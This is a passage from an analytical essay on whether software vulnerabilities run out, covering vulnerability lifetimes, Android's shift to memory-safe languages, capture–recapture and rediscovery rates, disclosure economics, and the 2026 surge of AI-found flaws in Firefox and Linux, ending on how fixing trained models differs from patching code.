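Shi and colleagues recognised this problem for the last few releases, but it can't explain a decline that lasted most of two decades in OpenBSD. Vulnerability density can also fall because developers add a lot of code in which nobody has found a vulnerability yet. Still, the long decline fits what Ozment and Schechter found in the old code, and I take it as moderate support for their finding.

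The density in newly written code fluctuated with no clear downward trend. Shi and colleagues concluded that both products had become more secure overall, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

### How long vulnerabilities survive

Some researchers have measured how long vulnerabilities survive instead of how many people find, because survival times depend less on how many people are searching. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) did this for 11 open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and OpenSSL, in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* They matched 5,914 publicly listed vulnerabilities to their fixes, then used the history of the lines around each fix to estimate when the vulnerability had entered the code. The estimates for individual vulnerabilities were often wrong by years, but the average was accurate enough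 to use. In 1,171 cases with known dates, the method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days.

The average vulnerability lasted 1,501 days, or just over four years. Project averages ranged from about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to almost nine in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Overall, the lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution with a half-life of 1,041 days, so about half of the vulnerabilities were gone within three years.

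This sounds like depletion, but it needn't be. Suppose that developers add 100 vulnerabilities a year and that each lasts four years on average. The product will eventually contain about 400, and people will find 100 a year for as long as developers keep adding 100. The lifetimes will follow an exponential curve if every vulnerability has the same chance of discovery each year, yet the supply will never shrink. In general,

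vulnerabilities present = number added per year × average lifetime in years.

A developer can therefore reduce the supply by adding fewer vulnerabilities or by finding them sooner. Alexopoulos and colleagues saw little sign of either. The average age of a vulnerability at repair rose by about 43 days a year. The researchers thought it more likely that developers were adding vulnerabilities at least as fast as they fixed them, while the code as a whole grew older. The average age could also have risen if developers were adding fewer vulnerabilities and clearing a backlog of old ones, but then the shape of the distribution of ages should have changed, and it remained exponential.

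Alexopoulos and colleagues did find that vulnerable code was younger on average than the rest of the code, and that the gap was widening in some projects, such as Chromium. This is one hopeful sign, because it suggests that the oldest parts are maturing, as one would expect from Ozment and Schechter's results. Another possible explanation is that nobody searches those parts any more. Alexopoulos and colleagues doubted that people search old code and even older code very differently, but they had no measurements to test this.

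They also looked for an effect of fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program many unusual inputs to make it fail. Modern fuzzers became common in open-source projects around 2016. Lifetimes should have risen at first, as the tools found very old vulnerabilities, and then fallen as they caught new ones early. In Linux, the researchers saw no such pattern in memory-management errors, which fuzzers are best at finding.

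One reason may be that the tools kept improving. A researcher reported a batch of vulnerabilities in Linux's USB code in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different team then found more in code that people had already fuzzed extensively. The public lists may also understate the benefit. Developers had fixed more than 3,000 Linux bugs found by a single fuzzer, but most such bugs are never listed.

Lifetimes in this sense are easy to confuse with the time developers take to repair a known vulnerability. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) reported a median lifetime of only 34 days for CVEs, the entries in the standard public list of vulnerabilities. It measured from the first public mention of a vulnerability, not from when the flaw entered the code, and left out repairs that took more than a year. Its result therefore shows how quickly developers respond and is not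 evidence about depletion. A different study, *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, measured from the introduction of the flaw, and half of the vulnerabilities in its data remained for more than a year.

### Android and the flow of new vulnerabilities

The largest improvement in these records is in Google's Android operating system, where the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). These vulnerabilities let a program read or change memory that it shouldn't touch. They are common in code written in C and C++, but other languages, such as Rust, prevent most of them automatically. From about 2019, Android's developers began writing more of their new code in such languages, while leaving most of the old code in place.

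Google (2024) attributed the fall to the exponential decay of vulnerabilities in old code. If the average lifetime of a vulnerability is L years, the fraction left after t years is e^(−t/L). With the 2.5-year average that Google used for its own software, five-year-old code should have about 7.4 (e²) times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. With the four-year average from Alexopoulos and colleagues, the figure is about 3.4. Google calculated these ratios from lifetimes rather than counting vulnerabilities in code of different ages, and the calculation assumes that people keep searching and eventually find everything. The ratios are therefore weaker evidence than the counts from OpenBSD.

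The same formula gives a rough check on the explanation. If Android's developers had added no memory-safety vulnerabilities after 2019, decay alone would have reduced the yearly count from 223 to about 30 by 2024. Google's projection for that year was 36, which is surprisingly close given that the developers were still adding C++ code, so something else probably contributed. Google mentioned parallel work to make its C and C++ code safer. Less searching for vulnerabilities could also have lowered the count, but Google published no figures on search effort.

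Memory-safety errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time. It also estimated that Android's Rust code had 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in C and C++. The Rust figure is based on one vulnerability, which Google caught before release, in about five million lines. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because people have had much longer to find vulnerabilities in the older code. Still, only a very large error could cancel a difference of several thousand times.

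Android had been through years of patching and automated searches for flaws before this, and Google called the effort to keep up with new vulnerabilities "a losing battle". Finding and fixing flaws became much more effective once developers could write new code that mostly lacked them.

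## How often two searchers find the same flaw

A discovery curve is hard to interpret because nobody records how much effort people put into searching. The overlap between what searchers find is another clue to how many flaws remain, and it doesn't require a measure of effort. When two people search the same program separately, the less often they find the same flaws, the more flaws there probably are. The usual measure of overlap is the rediscovery rate, the share of known flaws that a second party finds independently within a stated time.

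### Estimating the supply from the overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture–recapture, works for flaws. Suppose one searcher finds 40 flaws and another finds 50, with 10 in common. The first searcher has found 20% of the second searcher's flaws. If those 50 are a fair sample, the first searcher has found about 20% of all the flaws, so the total is about 200. In general,

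estimated number of flaws = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both.

The two searchers have found 80 different flaws between them, which leaves about 120 unfound. This estimate is rough because it depends on the small number of flaws that both found. Even if the program has exactly 200 flaws, chance could easily put that number anywhere between 5 and 15, which would give estimates of the total from 400 down to 133.

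A more serious problem is that the two searches may not be independent. Suppose the program has 2,000 flaws, but both searchers use a tool that can detect only 200 of them. They could find 40 and 50 flaws with 10 in common, and the formula would still give 200, a tenth of the true total. Shared habits, such as starting with the same well-known components, also make the estimate too low.

The estimate can be far too low even when the searchers have nothing in common, because some flaws are easier to find than others. The system in the earlier example has 10 common flaws, 1,000 uncommon ones and a million rare ones. If two groups each use it 10 million times, each group will find about 10,960 flaws, and about 1,110 of these will be the same. The formula then gives a total of about 108,000, roughly a ninth of the true number. Most of the shared flaws are the 1,010 common and uncommon ones, which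 are the easiest to find.

Searchers who specialise in different kinds of flaw will find too few flaws in common, which makes the estimate too high. When searchers work in similar ways, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

### When disclosure pays

Rediscovery also matters to anyone deciding whether to report a vulnerability. Rescorla considered a researcher who is the first to find one. If the researcher tells the developer, the developer publishes a patch, and attackers learn about the vulnerability from it. They can then break into unpatched machines. Cpub is the cost of these public attacks.

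If the researcher stays silent, there is no cost unless an attacker finds the same vulnerability, which happens with probability p. The attacker then exploits it secretly, at a cost of Cpriv, until somebody notices. The developer publishes a patch at that point, and the public attacks follow anyway. Disclosure therefore lowers the expected cost of attacks only if

p(Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub.

Disclosing a flaw reduces expected harm only if the chance of rediscovery, p, times the combined harm of the secret and public attacks that follow when an attacker finds it first is greater than the harm of the attacks that disclosure itself will cause. This means p has to be above 50% if secret and public attacks are equally harmful, but only above 10% if secret attacks are nine times as harmful.

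Rescorla expected p to be very small. If people find vulnerabilities in random order, the chance that someone will find a particular one can't exceed the share of vulnerabilities that people will ever find, and that share is tiny if the supply is huge. Even with some assumptions that favoured disclosure, such as treating every rediscoverer as an attacker, he found little evidence that disclosure was worthwhile. When a critic on a mailing list objected that people tend to find the same bugs, Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

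He also noted that the calculation changes if a developer can fix a vulnerability without revealing it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can often do this, because it doesn't have to send users a patch that attackers could examine.

### What researchers have measured

Ozment made an early attempt to measure rediscovery, using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Microsoft credited outside reporters for 182 vulnerabilities, and Ozment confirmed that two or three people had independently reported each of 14 of them (7.7%). He could count a second report only if it arrived while Microsoft was preparing the patch, which usually took less than three months. Once a patch is public, people have little reason to report the vulnerability again, so the true rate of rediscovery is probably higher.

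*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used the same kind of window for a much larger collection of mostly serious vulnerabilities. It found a second, separate report for 340 of the 2,679 (12.7%). *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 31,000 reports on Chromium and Firefox, separating stable releases, which most people use, from development releases, which are mainly for testers.

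*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) measured how often other people found and disclosed vulnerabilities that a private group already knew about. It used data obtained by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, on about 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability) that the group had kept secret.

| Study | Software | Period | Time allowed for a second find | Rediscovery rate |
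|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft products | 2002–2004 | Until the patch, usually under 3 months | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome | 2009–2017 | Until the patch | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox | 2012–2016 | Until the patch | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android | 2015–2016 | Until the patch | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | Until the patch | 3.5% |
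| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection | 2002–2016 | 90 days | 0.9% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection | 2002–2016 | 1 year | 5.8% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection | 2002–2016 | 14 years | 40% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, stable | 2008–2022 | Until the patch, 81 days on average | 8.6% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, development | 2008–2022 | Until the patch, 12 days on average | 4.3% |
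| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, stable | 2012–2022 | Until the patch, 74 days on average | 9.3% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, development | 2012–2022 | Until the patch, 103 days on average | 12.4% |

The rates depend heavily on how long a second searcher has to find the flaw. Chromium's development releases have half the rediscovery rate of its stable ones, but developers patched flaws in them almost seven times as fast, and far fewer outsiders were searching them. The OpenSSL rate rests on only two rediscoveries, and the project's records are incomplete. They credit only Google's Neel Mehta with finding the Heartbleed vulnerability, although he and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in the code for years.

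Different time windows can't explain why the RAND figures are lower than the rest. Within three months, other people had rediscovered 9.5% of the Chrome vulnerabilities and 20.2% of the Android ones, but under 1% of those in the private collection RAND studied. Ablon and Bogart suggested that private groups look for different vulnerabilities and use different methods from people who publish their finds. They also noted that a small overlap could mean either that vulnerabilities are plentiful or that they are very hard to find. The collection was small and, as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted, possibly idiosyncratic.

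Ozment was right that rediscovery is too common to ignore, but this doesn't show that disclosure does more good than harm. At his rate of 7.7%, disclosure is worthwhile under Rescorla's inequality only if secret attacks do at least 12 times as much damage as public ones. At the Android rate, they must do about 3.6 times as much. The true p may be higher, because a secret vulnerability can remain in use for years after these windows close. It may also be lower, because many rediscoverers are not attackers. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited.

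### Merged records and independent finds

The first version of the paper by Herr and colleagues, from July 2017, used labels in Chromium's bug tracker to identify duplicates. But a duplicate label shows only that two reports concern the same flaw, and both may come from the same source. Many of the duplicates consisted only of reports filed by ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system, and some people had also reported the same flaw more than once.

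Herr and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and went through the duplicates by hand. Their revised version, published in October 2017, counted only those from two different parties. The rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points, to the figures in the table. They found no such problem in the Android data, but the Android rate, the highest in the study, is also the hardest to check because Google had compiled the data partly from an internal database that outsiders couldn't inspect.

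Even the revised figures include cases in which ClusterFuzz and an outsider found the same vulnerability, perhaps with similar tools. Herr and colleagues argued that these cases belong in the figures because attackers can use those tools too. That is a good reason to count them in Rescorla's p, which concerns only whether an attacker will find the vulnerability. But they make the figures less suitable for estimating the total supply of vulnerabilities, because two similar tools will find some of the same ones even when the supply is large.

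Searchers also influence each other. Herr and colleagues gave the example of two well-known researchers whose published finds in Microsoft's malware scanner would lead others to search it. If one of these later searchers finds a vulnerability that somebody else has already reported, the two finds aren't fully independent, even if neither person knew of the other's report.

### Easy flaws and hidden ones

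The timing of rediscoveries is better evidence about the supply of vulnerabilities than the overall rediscovery rate is. Atefi and colleagues found that the chance of rediscovery fell quickly after the original report. For Chromium vulnerabilities that were still unpatched, their fitted curve gives a chance of about 1% on the first day, 0.2% on the tenth and 0.04% on the hundredth. If every vulnerability were equally easy to find and the search effort stayed constant, the chance would be the same each day until the patch.

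They concluded that a limited number of vulnerabilities are easy to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time. This fits the reliability models described earlier, in which flaws differ greatly in how easy they are to find. Other factors may also contribute to the early peak, such as new code attracting many searchers at once.

Vulnerabilities in stable releases also seemed harder to find. The weekly chance of rediscovering an unpatched vulnerability was generally lower in stable releases than in development releases, even though more outsiders were searching the stable versions. Atefi and colleagues inferred that people find and fix many of the easy vulnerabilities during development. This is decent evidence that repair leaves fewer easy vulnerabilities to find, and that release to a limited group of testers can eliminate many of them.

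The Chromium figures also allow a very rough estimate of how many vulnerabilities were present at any one time. People filed about 130 reports on stable releases in an average 81-day period. If these reports covered 8.6% of the vulnerabilities present, as the rediscovery rate suggests, there were about 1,500. But people reported several thousand over the 14 years, so either new code kept adding vulnerabilities or the estimate is too low. Both are probably true, since Chromium keeps changing and the vulnerabilities that are easiest to find account for a disproportionate share of rediscoveries.

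Atefi and colleagues also found that Google's and Mozilla's own staff reported significantly different types of vulnerability from outsiders. In Chromium, for example, staff most often reported that the program read or wrote outside its allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported that it used memory it had already released. The two groups could therefore find few of the same flaws even if each had found nearly all the flaws of the types it was good at finding.

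### Duplicate reports from AI tools

In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, the creator and lead maintainer of Linux, complained that AI-generated reports had made the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Tom's Hardware explained that researchers were running the same AI tools on the same code and could not see one another's reports. According to new documentation for Linux developers, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers tend to report bugs found with AI at once, often on the same day. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* reported that people on the list spent much of their time forwarding reports or replying that developers had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier.

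TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reported that concerns similar to those at Linux had led curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people for finding flaws in open-source software, to close or restrict their reward programmes. These complaints are about workload and don't include a rediscovery rate to compare with the earlier rates.

More duplicates could mean that few flaws remain, but they could also mean that more people are searching. Suppose each searcher independently finds 2% of a program's flaws. With five other searchers, the chance that at least one of them also finds a given flaw is about 10%. With 50 others, it is 64%, although the number of flaws hasn't changed. The chance is even higher if the searchers all use the same AI model.

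Two searchers who report the same flaw may not have found it independently. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quoted an open-source developer whose AI agents could find an exploit from a rough idea of what it was about, before the public patch was available. A vague remark in a public discussion might therefore prompt several reports that look independent.

The timing of the Linux reports suggests that people found the same bugs mainly because they searched in similar ways. A shrinking supply of flaws would make duplicates gradually more common, but it wouldn't cause several people to report the same bug on the same day. A common cause is more likely, such as a new model that many people try at once. The Linux duplicates are therefore weak evidence that flaws are running out.

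Developers could test this by comparing different tools. Suppose two people using the same AI model each find 100 flaws, with 90 in common. Capture–recapture gives an estimated total of about 111, so the search looks almost complete. If someone using a very different tool then finds 100 flaws, and the first person had found only 10 of them, the estimate rises to 1,000. The first pair had found nearly all the flaws their model could find, but most of the program's flaws remained.

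Fixing the duplicated flaws is still worthwhile and urgent. Attackers can run the same tools, so Rescorla's p may be close to 1 for these flaws, and keeping them secret would offer little protection. Fixing everything a popular tool can find also protects users against attackers who have nothing better, even if thousands of other flaws remain. This protection lasts until attackers get a tool that finds different flaws.

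## What a stronger search method does to the curve

In 2026, AI models gave people who search for vulnerabilities a much stronger tool. The Firefox browser is the best case to study because its developer, Mozilla, has published monthly counts of its security fixes and described how it found the flaws.

### Firefox in early 2026

Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs in Firefox each month in 2025. The monthly figures listed in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Willison, 2026) add up to 136 for the first half of the year and 122 for the second. The number then rose to 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April, which is about 1.6 times the total for all of 2025.

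The main change was the use of AI models to search for vulnerabilities. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in 2025. Mozilla then built its own search system and tried it with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. That search led to 271 of the fixes in Firefox 150, released in April.

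Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains how the system works. In earlier experiments, staff had asked models such as GPT-4 to read risky code and point out vulnerabilities, but the models produced too many false alarms. In the new system, the model tests the bugs it suspects. It receives part of the code and an instruction to find the bug in it, then writes and runs a test case meant to trigger that bug. If the test doesn't trigger it, the system discards the suspected bug. Many copies work at once on different files, and engineers remove duplicates, assess the rest and write fixes. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

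One of the flaws had been in Firefox for 15 years and another for 20. Mozilla's staff and outside researchers had already fuzzed some of the affected code extensively. One flaw appears only when a web page adds more than 65,535 rows to a table in a particular way. Its test case is tiny, but fuzzers had missed the flaw for years.

A simple calculation shows why the flat curve of 2025 gave so little warning. The number of flaws found in a month is roughly

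flaws remaining × chance of finding any one of them that month.

Mozilla's average of 21.5 fixes a month could therefore mean that Firefox had 1,000 flaws, each with a 2.15% chance of being found each month, or 10,000 flaws, each with a 0.215% chance. If developers added no new flaws, the number found would fall from the first half of the year to the second by about 12% if Firefox had started with 1,000 flaws, and by about 1% if it had started with 10,000. The actual fall was 10%, but a difference of 14 fixes could easily be due to chance. The curve reflected how hard people were searching and how good their tools were, and was almost no guide to how many flaws Firefox had.

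April's figure counts fixes shipped, and Firefox 150 included the results of a whole evaluation at once, so a lower number in May would not by itself have shown depletion. The model also wasn't the only source of fixes. Besides the 271 fixes, Mozilla attributed 41 to outside reports and split the other 111 roughly equally between further bugs found by Mythos Preview, bugs found by other AI models, and bugs found with older techniques such as fuzzing. The older techniques thus contributed about 37 fixes, more than Mozilla had made from all sources in any month of 2025, so people were evidently searching harder as well as using better tools.

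### Mozilla's argument that the supply will run out

When Mozilla released Firefox 150, it also published *The zero-days are numbered*, a hopeful account of what these finds meant. (A zero-day is a vulnerability that the developer doesn't yet know about.) Mozilla argued that attackers have long had an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Automated tools missed many flaws that an expert could find by reading the code, so an attacker could spend months of an expert's time looking for one. If a model can cheaply find any flaw an expert can, developers can find those flaws first.

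The argument depends on two claims about the flaws. Mozilla had seen no kind of vulnerability that human experts could find but Mythos Preview could not, and none that a top human expert could not have found. It expected this to remain true of future models, because people build software like Firefox in modules so that they can reason about whether each one is correct. Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that developers would at last be able to find them all.

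Every program has a finite number of defects, but premise 3 requires that this number be small and that new defects appear slowly. Mozilla's evidence also concerns kinds of flaw, and a model could find examples of every kind while still missing half the flaws of each. The claim that human experts could find every flaw is based on flaws that somebody has already found, which excludes any that both the experts and the model missed.

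Mozilla added a caveat in a footnote. If AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and their flaws may become harder to find at least as fast as models get better at finding them. Mozilla therefore called it essential to keep software understandable to humans, especially browsers and operating systems. Large neural networks are not understandable in this way from the start, so Mozilla's argument may be right about Firefox but not apply to chatbots.

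The failed attacks are better evidence for Mozilla's optimism. Researchers had several times escaped Firefox's sandbox, which isolates a web page from the rest of the computer, by tampering with the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla changed the design to lock these templates by default instead of repairing each case. Mozilla's logs record many attempts by the AI models to use this route, all of which failed. Like Android's move to safer languages, this design change removed a whole class of flaws, including any that nobody had found yet.

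### What happened after April

In May, Mozilla acknowledged that it had not found all the hidden bugs in Firefox. It was concentrating its searches on parts of the code that staff or automated signals had picked out. Six months later it was still finding more bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) wrote in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* on 2 November that many recent releases had included more security fixes, and that Mozilla was continuing to search with the most advanced models.

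Counting entries in Mozilla's security advisories is a poor way to extend the monthly series. In April, Mozilla grouped bugs found by its own staff, so Firefox 150 had 316 of them under three CVE numbers. By October it was giving each bug its own number. The same number of bugs could therefore produce a hundred times as many entries in the autumn as in the spring. Counts per release aren't comparable either, because Mozilla moved to a faster schedule in September. From 13 October to 24 November, it issued a security advisory for the desktop browser every week and a new major version every other week. Braun and Kerschbaumer warned that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since companies don't have to assign numbers to flaws they find internally.

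Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), dated 13 October, lists at least 20 high-severity flaws, each with its own entry. Mozilla's staff found at least nine of them, Amy Burnett of OpenAI at least six, and other outsiders at least five. This single release fixed about as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla fixed across all severities in a typical month of 2025, so the rate had not returned to its old level half a year after the surge.

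In early November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research that it first offered only to selected customers. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reported that the model had helped find 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla assigned the severity rating and, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), had begun to distribute fixes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also shown 30 known issues to be more serious than people had thought.

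Mozilla's own staff had searched with AI for more than half a year, and these 81 flaws had either survived that search or appeared during it. The number of defects could still be finite, but Mozilla was clearly some way from finding them all. Knowing the age of each flaw would help separate those the earlier searches missed, such as flaws in ten-year-old code, from those introduced by new code, such as code written in August.

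### Whether each new model finds fewer

If repairs are using up the supply of flaws, a later search of similar strength and cost should find fewer. The results for Firefox look a little like this, but those for Linux don't. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) described one set of Linux results, from a team at Arizona State University led by Yan Shoshitaishvili. The other set comes from OpenAI, which ran GPT-6 Cyber and an earlier model on the same research system.

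| Software | Search | Flaws | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 14 of high severity | Ben Asher and colleagues |
| Firefox | Claude Mythos Preview, fixes in April 2026 | 180 of high severity | Mozilla |
| Firefox | GPT-6 Cyber, announced November 2026 | 81 of high severity | The Hacker News |
| Linux | Arizona State, older GPT models | about 300 | WeLiveSecurity |
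| Linux | Arizona State, with improved workflows | about 600 | WeLiveSecurity |
| Linux | Arizona State, with training on known flaws | about 1,000 | WeLiveSecurity |
| Linux | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 exploited | Bot Mutiny |
| Linux | OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | 948 exploited | Bot Mutiny |

The fall from 180 to 81 in Firefox is weak evidence that Mozilla had removed many of the flaws that could be found. Mozilla and OpenAI used different systems and perhaps very different budgets, and Firefox had gained months of new code in between.

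The Linux results show how much the apparent number of flaws depends on the search method. The Arizona team more than tripled the number of flaws it found, mostly by changing how its models worked, and eventually found them faster than it could report them. OpenAI's stronger model exploited more than five times as many flaws as the earlier one, although part of that gain may have come from its being better at writing exploits. Neither comparison can test for depletion, because both measure how many more flaws a better search finds, not how many remain after repair.

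A better test would be to run the same model on the same code, with the same budget, after each round of repairs. This is now practical because the money spent on running a model provides a measure of search effort, which the older studies lacked. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, a single $1.2 million run of GPT-6 Cyber found 948 Linux flaws, each of which would let someone with limited access to a computer gain greater control of it. That is about $1,270 per flaw. If a second run after repairs cost the same but found only 100 flaws, or $12,000 per flaw, that would be strong evidence that the model had found nearly all the flaws it could, though a stronger model might still find thousands more.

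### The wider record

The Linux curve was also flat for a time. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) described a graph by Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Versions 6.9 to 6.19 averaged about 500 CVEs each. The number rose to about 1,000 from version 7.0 and passed 1,500 in version 7.2, with AI tools finding most of the bugs. The vast majority were low priority or in obsolete parts of the code. Maintainers got rid of some by deleting a batch of old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, an old kind of digital telephone line, which also removed any undiscovered flaws in that code.

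It is too early to say that the flood is easing, though there were hints of this in November. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) relayed a report that Torvalds thought the worst might be over, and Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reported encouraging progress in reducing kernel bugs. But the test version of Linux that prompted his remarks was itself large, partly because it included code he had been too busy to add to the previous one. OpenAI had also published its 948 flaws only days earlier. Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (2026) reported that a third of these were already under public discussion, which leaves more than 600 that were not.

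*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed across all software in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft's monthly security updates covered 169 vulnerabilities in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and a record 622 in July. Such totals depend on how vulnerabilities are counted as well as how many are found. Only 208 of the 571 in June were Microsoft's own, and a change of counting policy like Mozilla's can turn three entries into hundreds. That change doesn't explain the rise in Firefox fixes from 25 in January to 423 in April, because Mozilla counted individual bugs.

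An analysis that Google published in September suggests that the new finds were not mostly trivial, though many of those in Linux were. It found that vulnerabilities discovered by AI are more likely to enable remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer over a network (reported in Kovacs, 2026, *Google*). This may be partly because people ask the models to look for such flaws, which are among the most valuable to find.

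### The case for a decline and the case against a complete clean-up

Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, writing for WeLiveSecurity in August, gave a reason to expect an eventual decline. People have written far more software over the past 30 years than human experts could check, but AI might be able to check all of it. After that, only better models would find new flaws in old code, and developers would use the same models to check new code before release. Anscombe acknowledged that this might be misplaced optimism.

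AI could reduce both the number of vulnerabilities that developers add each year and the time each one survives. If developers added half as many and each lasted a quarter as long, a product would eventually have an eighth as many at any one time. Mozilla planned to reduce the number added by scanning every change to Firefox as developers submit it. The danger, which Mozilla notes in a footnote, is that AI also helps people write much more code, and that this code is harder to check.

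Saxe (2026) argued in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* that removing every security flaw is impossible. He agreed that cheap, very capable AI could find and fix many flaws with little human help. His main example is memory-safety errors, which a searcher can recognise without knowing what the program is for. Other flaws depend on what an organisation wants the program to do. Suppose a hospital lets only doctors who are US citizens see certain records, but its program also shows them to nurse practitioners who are citizens. If the rule isn't written down where the AI can read it, the code may look correct.

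Saxe also pointed out that nobody can tell when the last flaw is gone. He compared the search to fishing in a murky lake, an image he credited to the security researcher Halvar Flake. If you stop catching fish, the lake may be empty, or you may need a net instead of a rod. Firefox in 2025 is a good example, though people were still finding about 20 flaws a month.

Mathematical proof can rule out some flaws without testing every case, but only under stated assumptions. In Saxe's example, a program provably can't leak secrets as long as its input is safe. When it downloads its input from a trusted website that attackers have taken over, the program is no longer secure, even though the proof is still valid. Many attackers also don't need a software flaw, because they can persuade people to hand over their passwords.

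Saxe and Mozilla disagree less than their titles suggest. Saxe wanted developers to fix as many flaws as possible, and thought they could make new ones very expensive for attackers to find, especially in widely used software. Most of the Firefox flaws that Mozilla described involve memory errors or escapes from the sandbox, where it is fairly clear what the program should never do. Such flaws now look likely to become much rarer and stay that way in projects that can afford the search and keep up with the repairs. Saxe has the better argument about flaws that depend on unwritten rules or on how people behave.

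### Search and use as sources of discovery

Very few of these discoveries seem to have come from someone using a program and seeing it fail. Of the 423 bugs that Mozilla fixed in April, its own staff found 382 through deliberate searches, and many of the 41 outside reports probably came from searches too. The oldest flaws had been in Firefox's code for 15 and 20 years, and people were using the browser all that time.

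Hardly anyone makes a table with more than 65,535 rows by accident, but an attacker who knows about that flaw can make one whenever they want. Fixing the flaw barely changes how often the browser fails for ordinary users, but it gives attackers one less way to exploit the browser.

The surge of 2026 is therefore good evidence that searching for flaws and repairing them works, but much weaker evidence for premise 1, that use reveals flaws. Mozilla could have run most of the same searches on an unreleased version of Firefox. Publishing the source code let OpenAI and independent researchers search too, but a developer can get part of that benefit by giving selected testers access.

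Searching on this scale also needs an automatic way to recognise a failure. Mozilla's models could test huge numbers of guesses because a standard tool detects when a program misuses its memory. No comparable tool detects a chatbot's plausible but wrong answer about tax law. Somebody who knows the right answer has to notice the mistake, and for many questions that person is more likely to be a user than one of the developer's staff.

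## What it means to fix a trained model

When someone finds a flaw in Firefox, an engineer can change the code that causes it. Nobody can do this for a chatbot that gives a wrong answer about tax law. Its developer has to train the model further, change its instructions, block some of its answers or go back to an earlier version, and each of these can affect much more than that one answer. Premise 2 requires fixes to remove more flaws than they add. Ordinary software meets this requirement fairly easily, but trained models may not.

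### How often code patches fail

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes for 3,094 publicly listed vulnerabilities in open-source software. The median fix changed seven lines of code, and only 6% changed more than 100.

To find bad fixes, Li and Paxson looked for vulnerabilities that developers had returned to more than a day after the first fix. They found 440, or 14.2% of the total, and examined a random 50 by hand. In 26 cases the first fix had left the vulnerability partly open, and in 17 it had introduced a new error. Four cases had both problems. At these rates, about 7% of security fixes in the whole collection were incomplete and about 5% were harmful. Developers typically took another six months to complete an incomplete fix and about a month to correct a harmful one.

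The true figures are probably higher, because the search missed later corrections whose descriptions didn't mention the original fix or the vulnerability. Li and Paxson also cite earlier studies of general bug fixes, in which 9% of fixes were bad in three Java projects and 15% to 25% were bad in several versions of Linux.

Even so, most patches work. If 100 fixes remove 93 flaws and add five, the program has 88 fewer flaws. But a vulnerability may never affect an ordinary user, while a bad patch for it can crash the program for everyone who installs it. Patching may still be right if attackers are about to exploit the vulnerability, but it can make the program less reliable in normal use.

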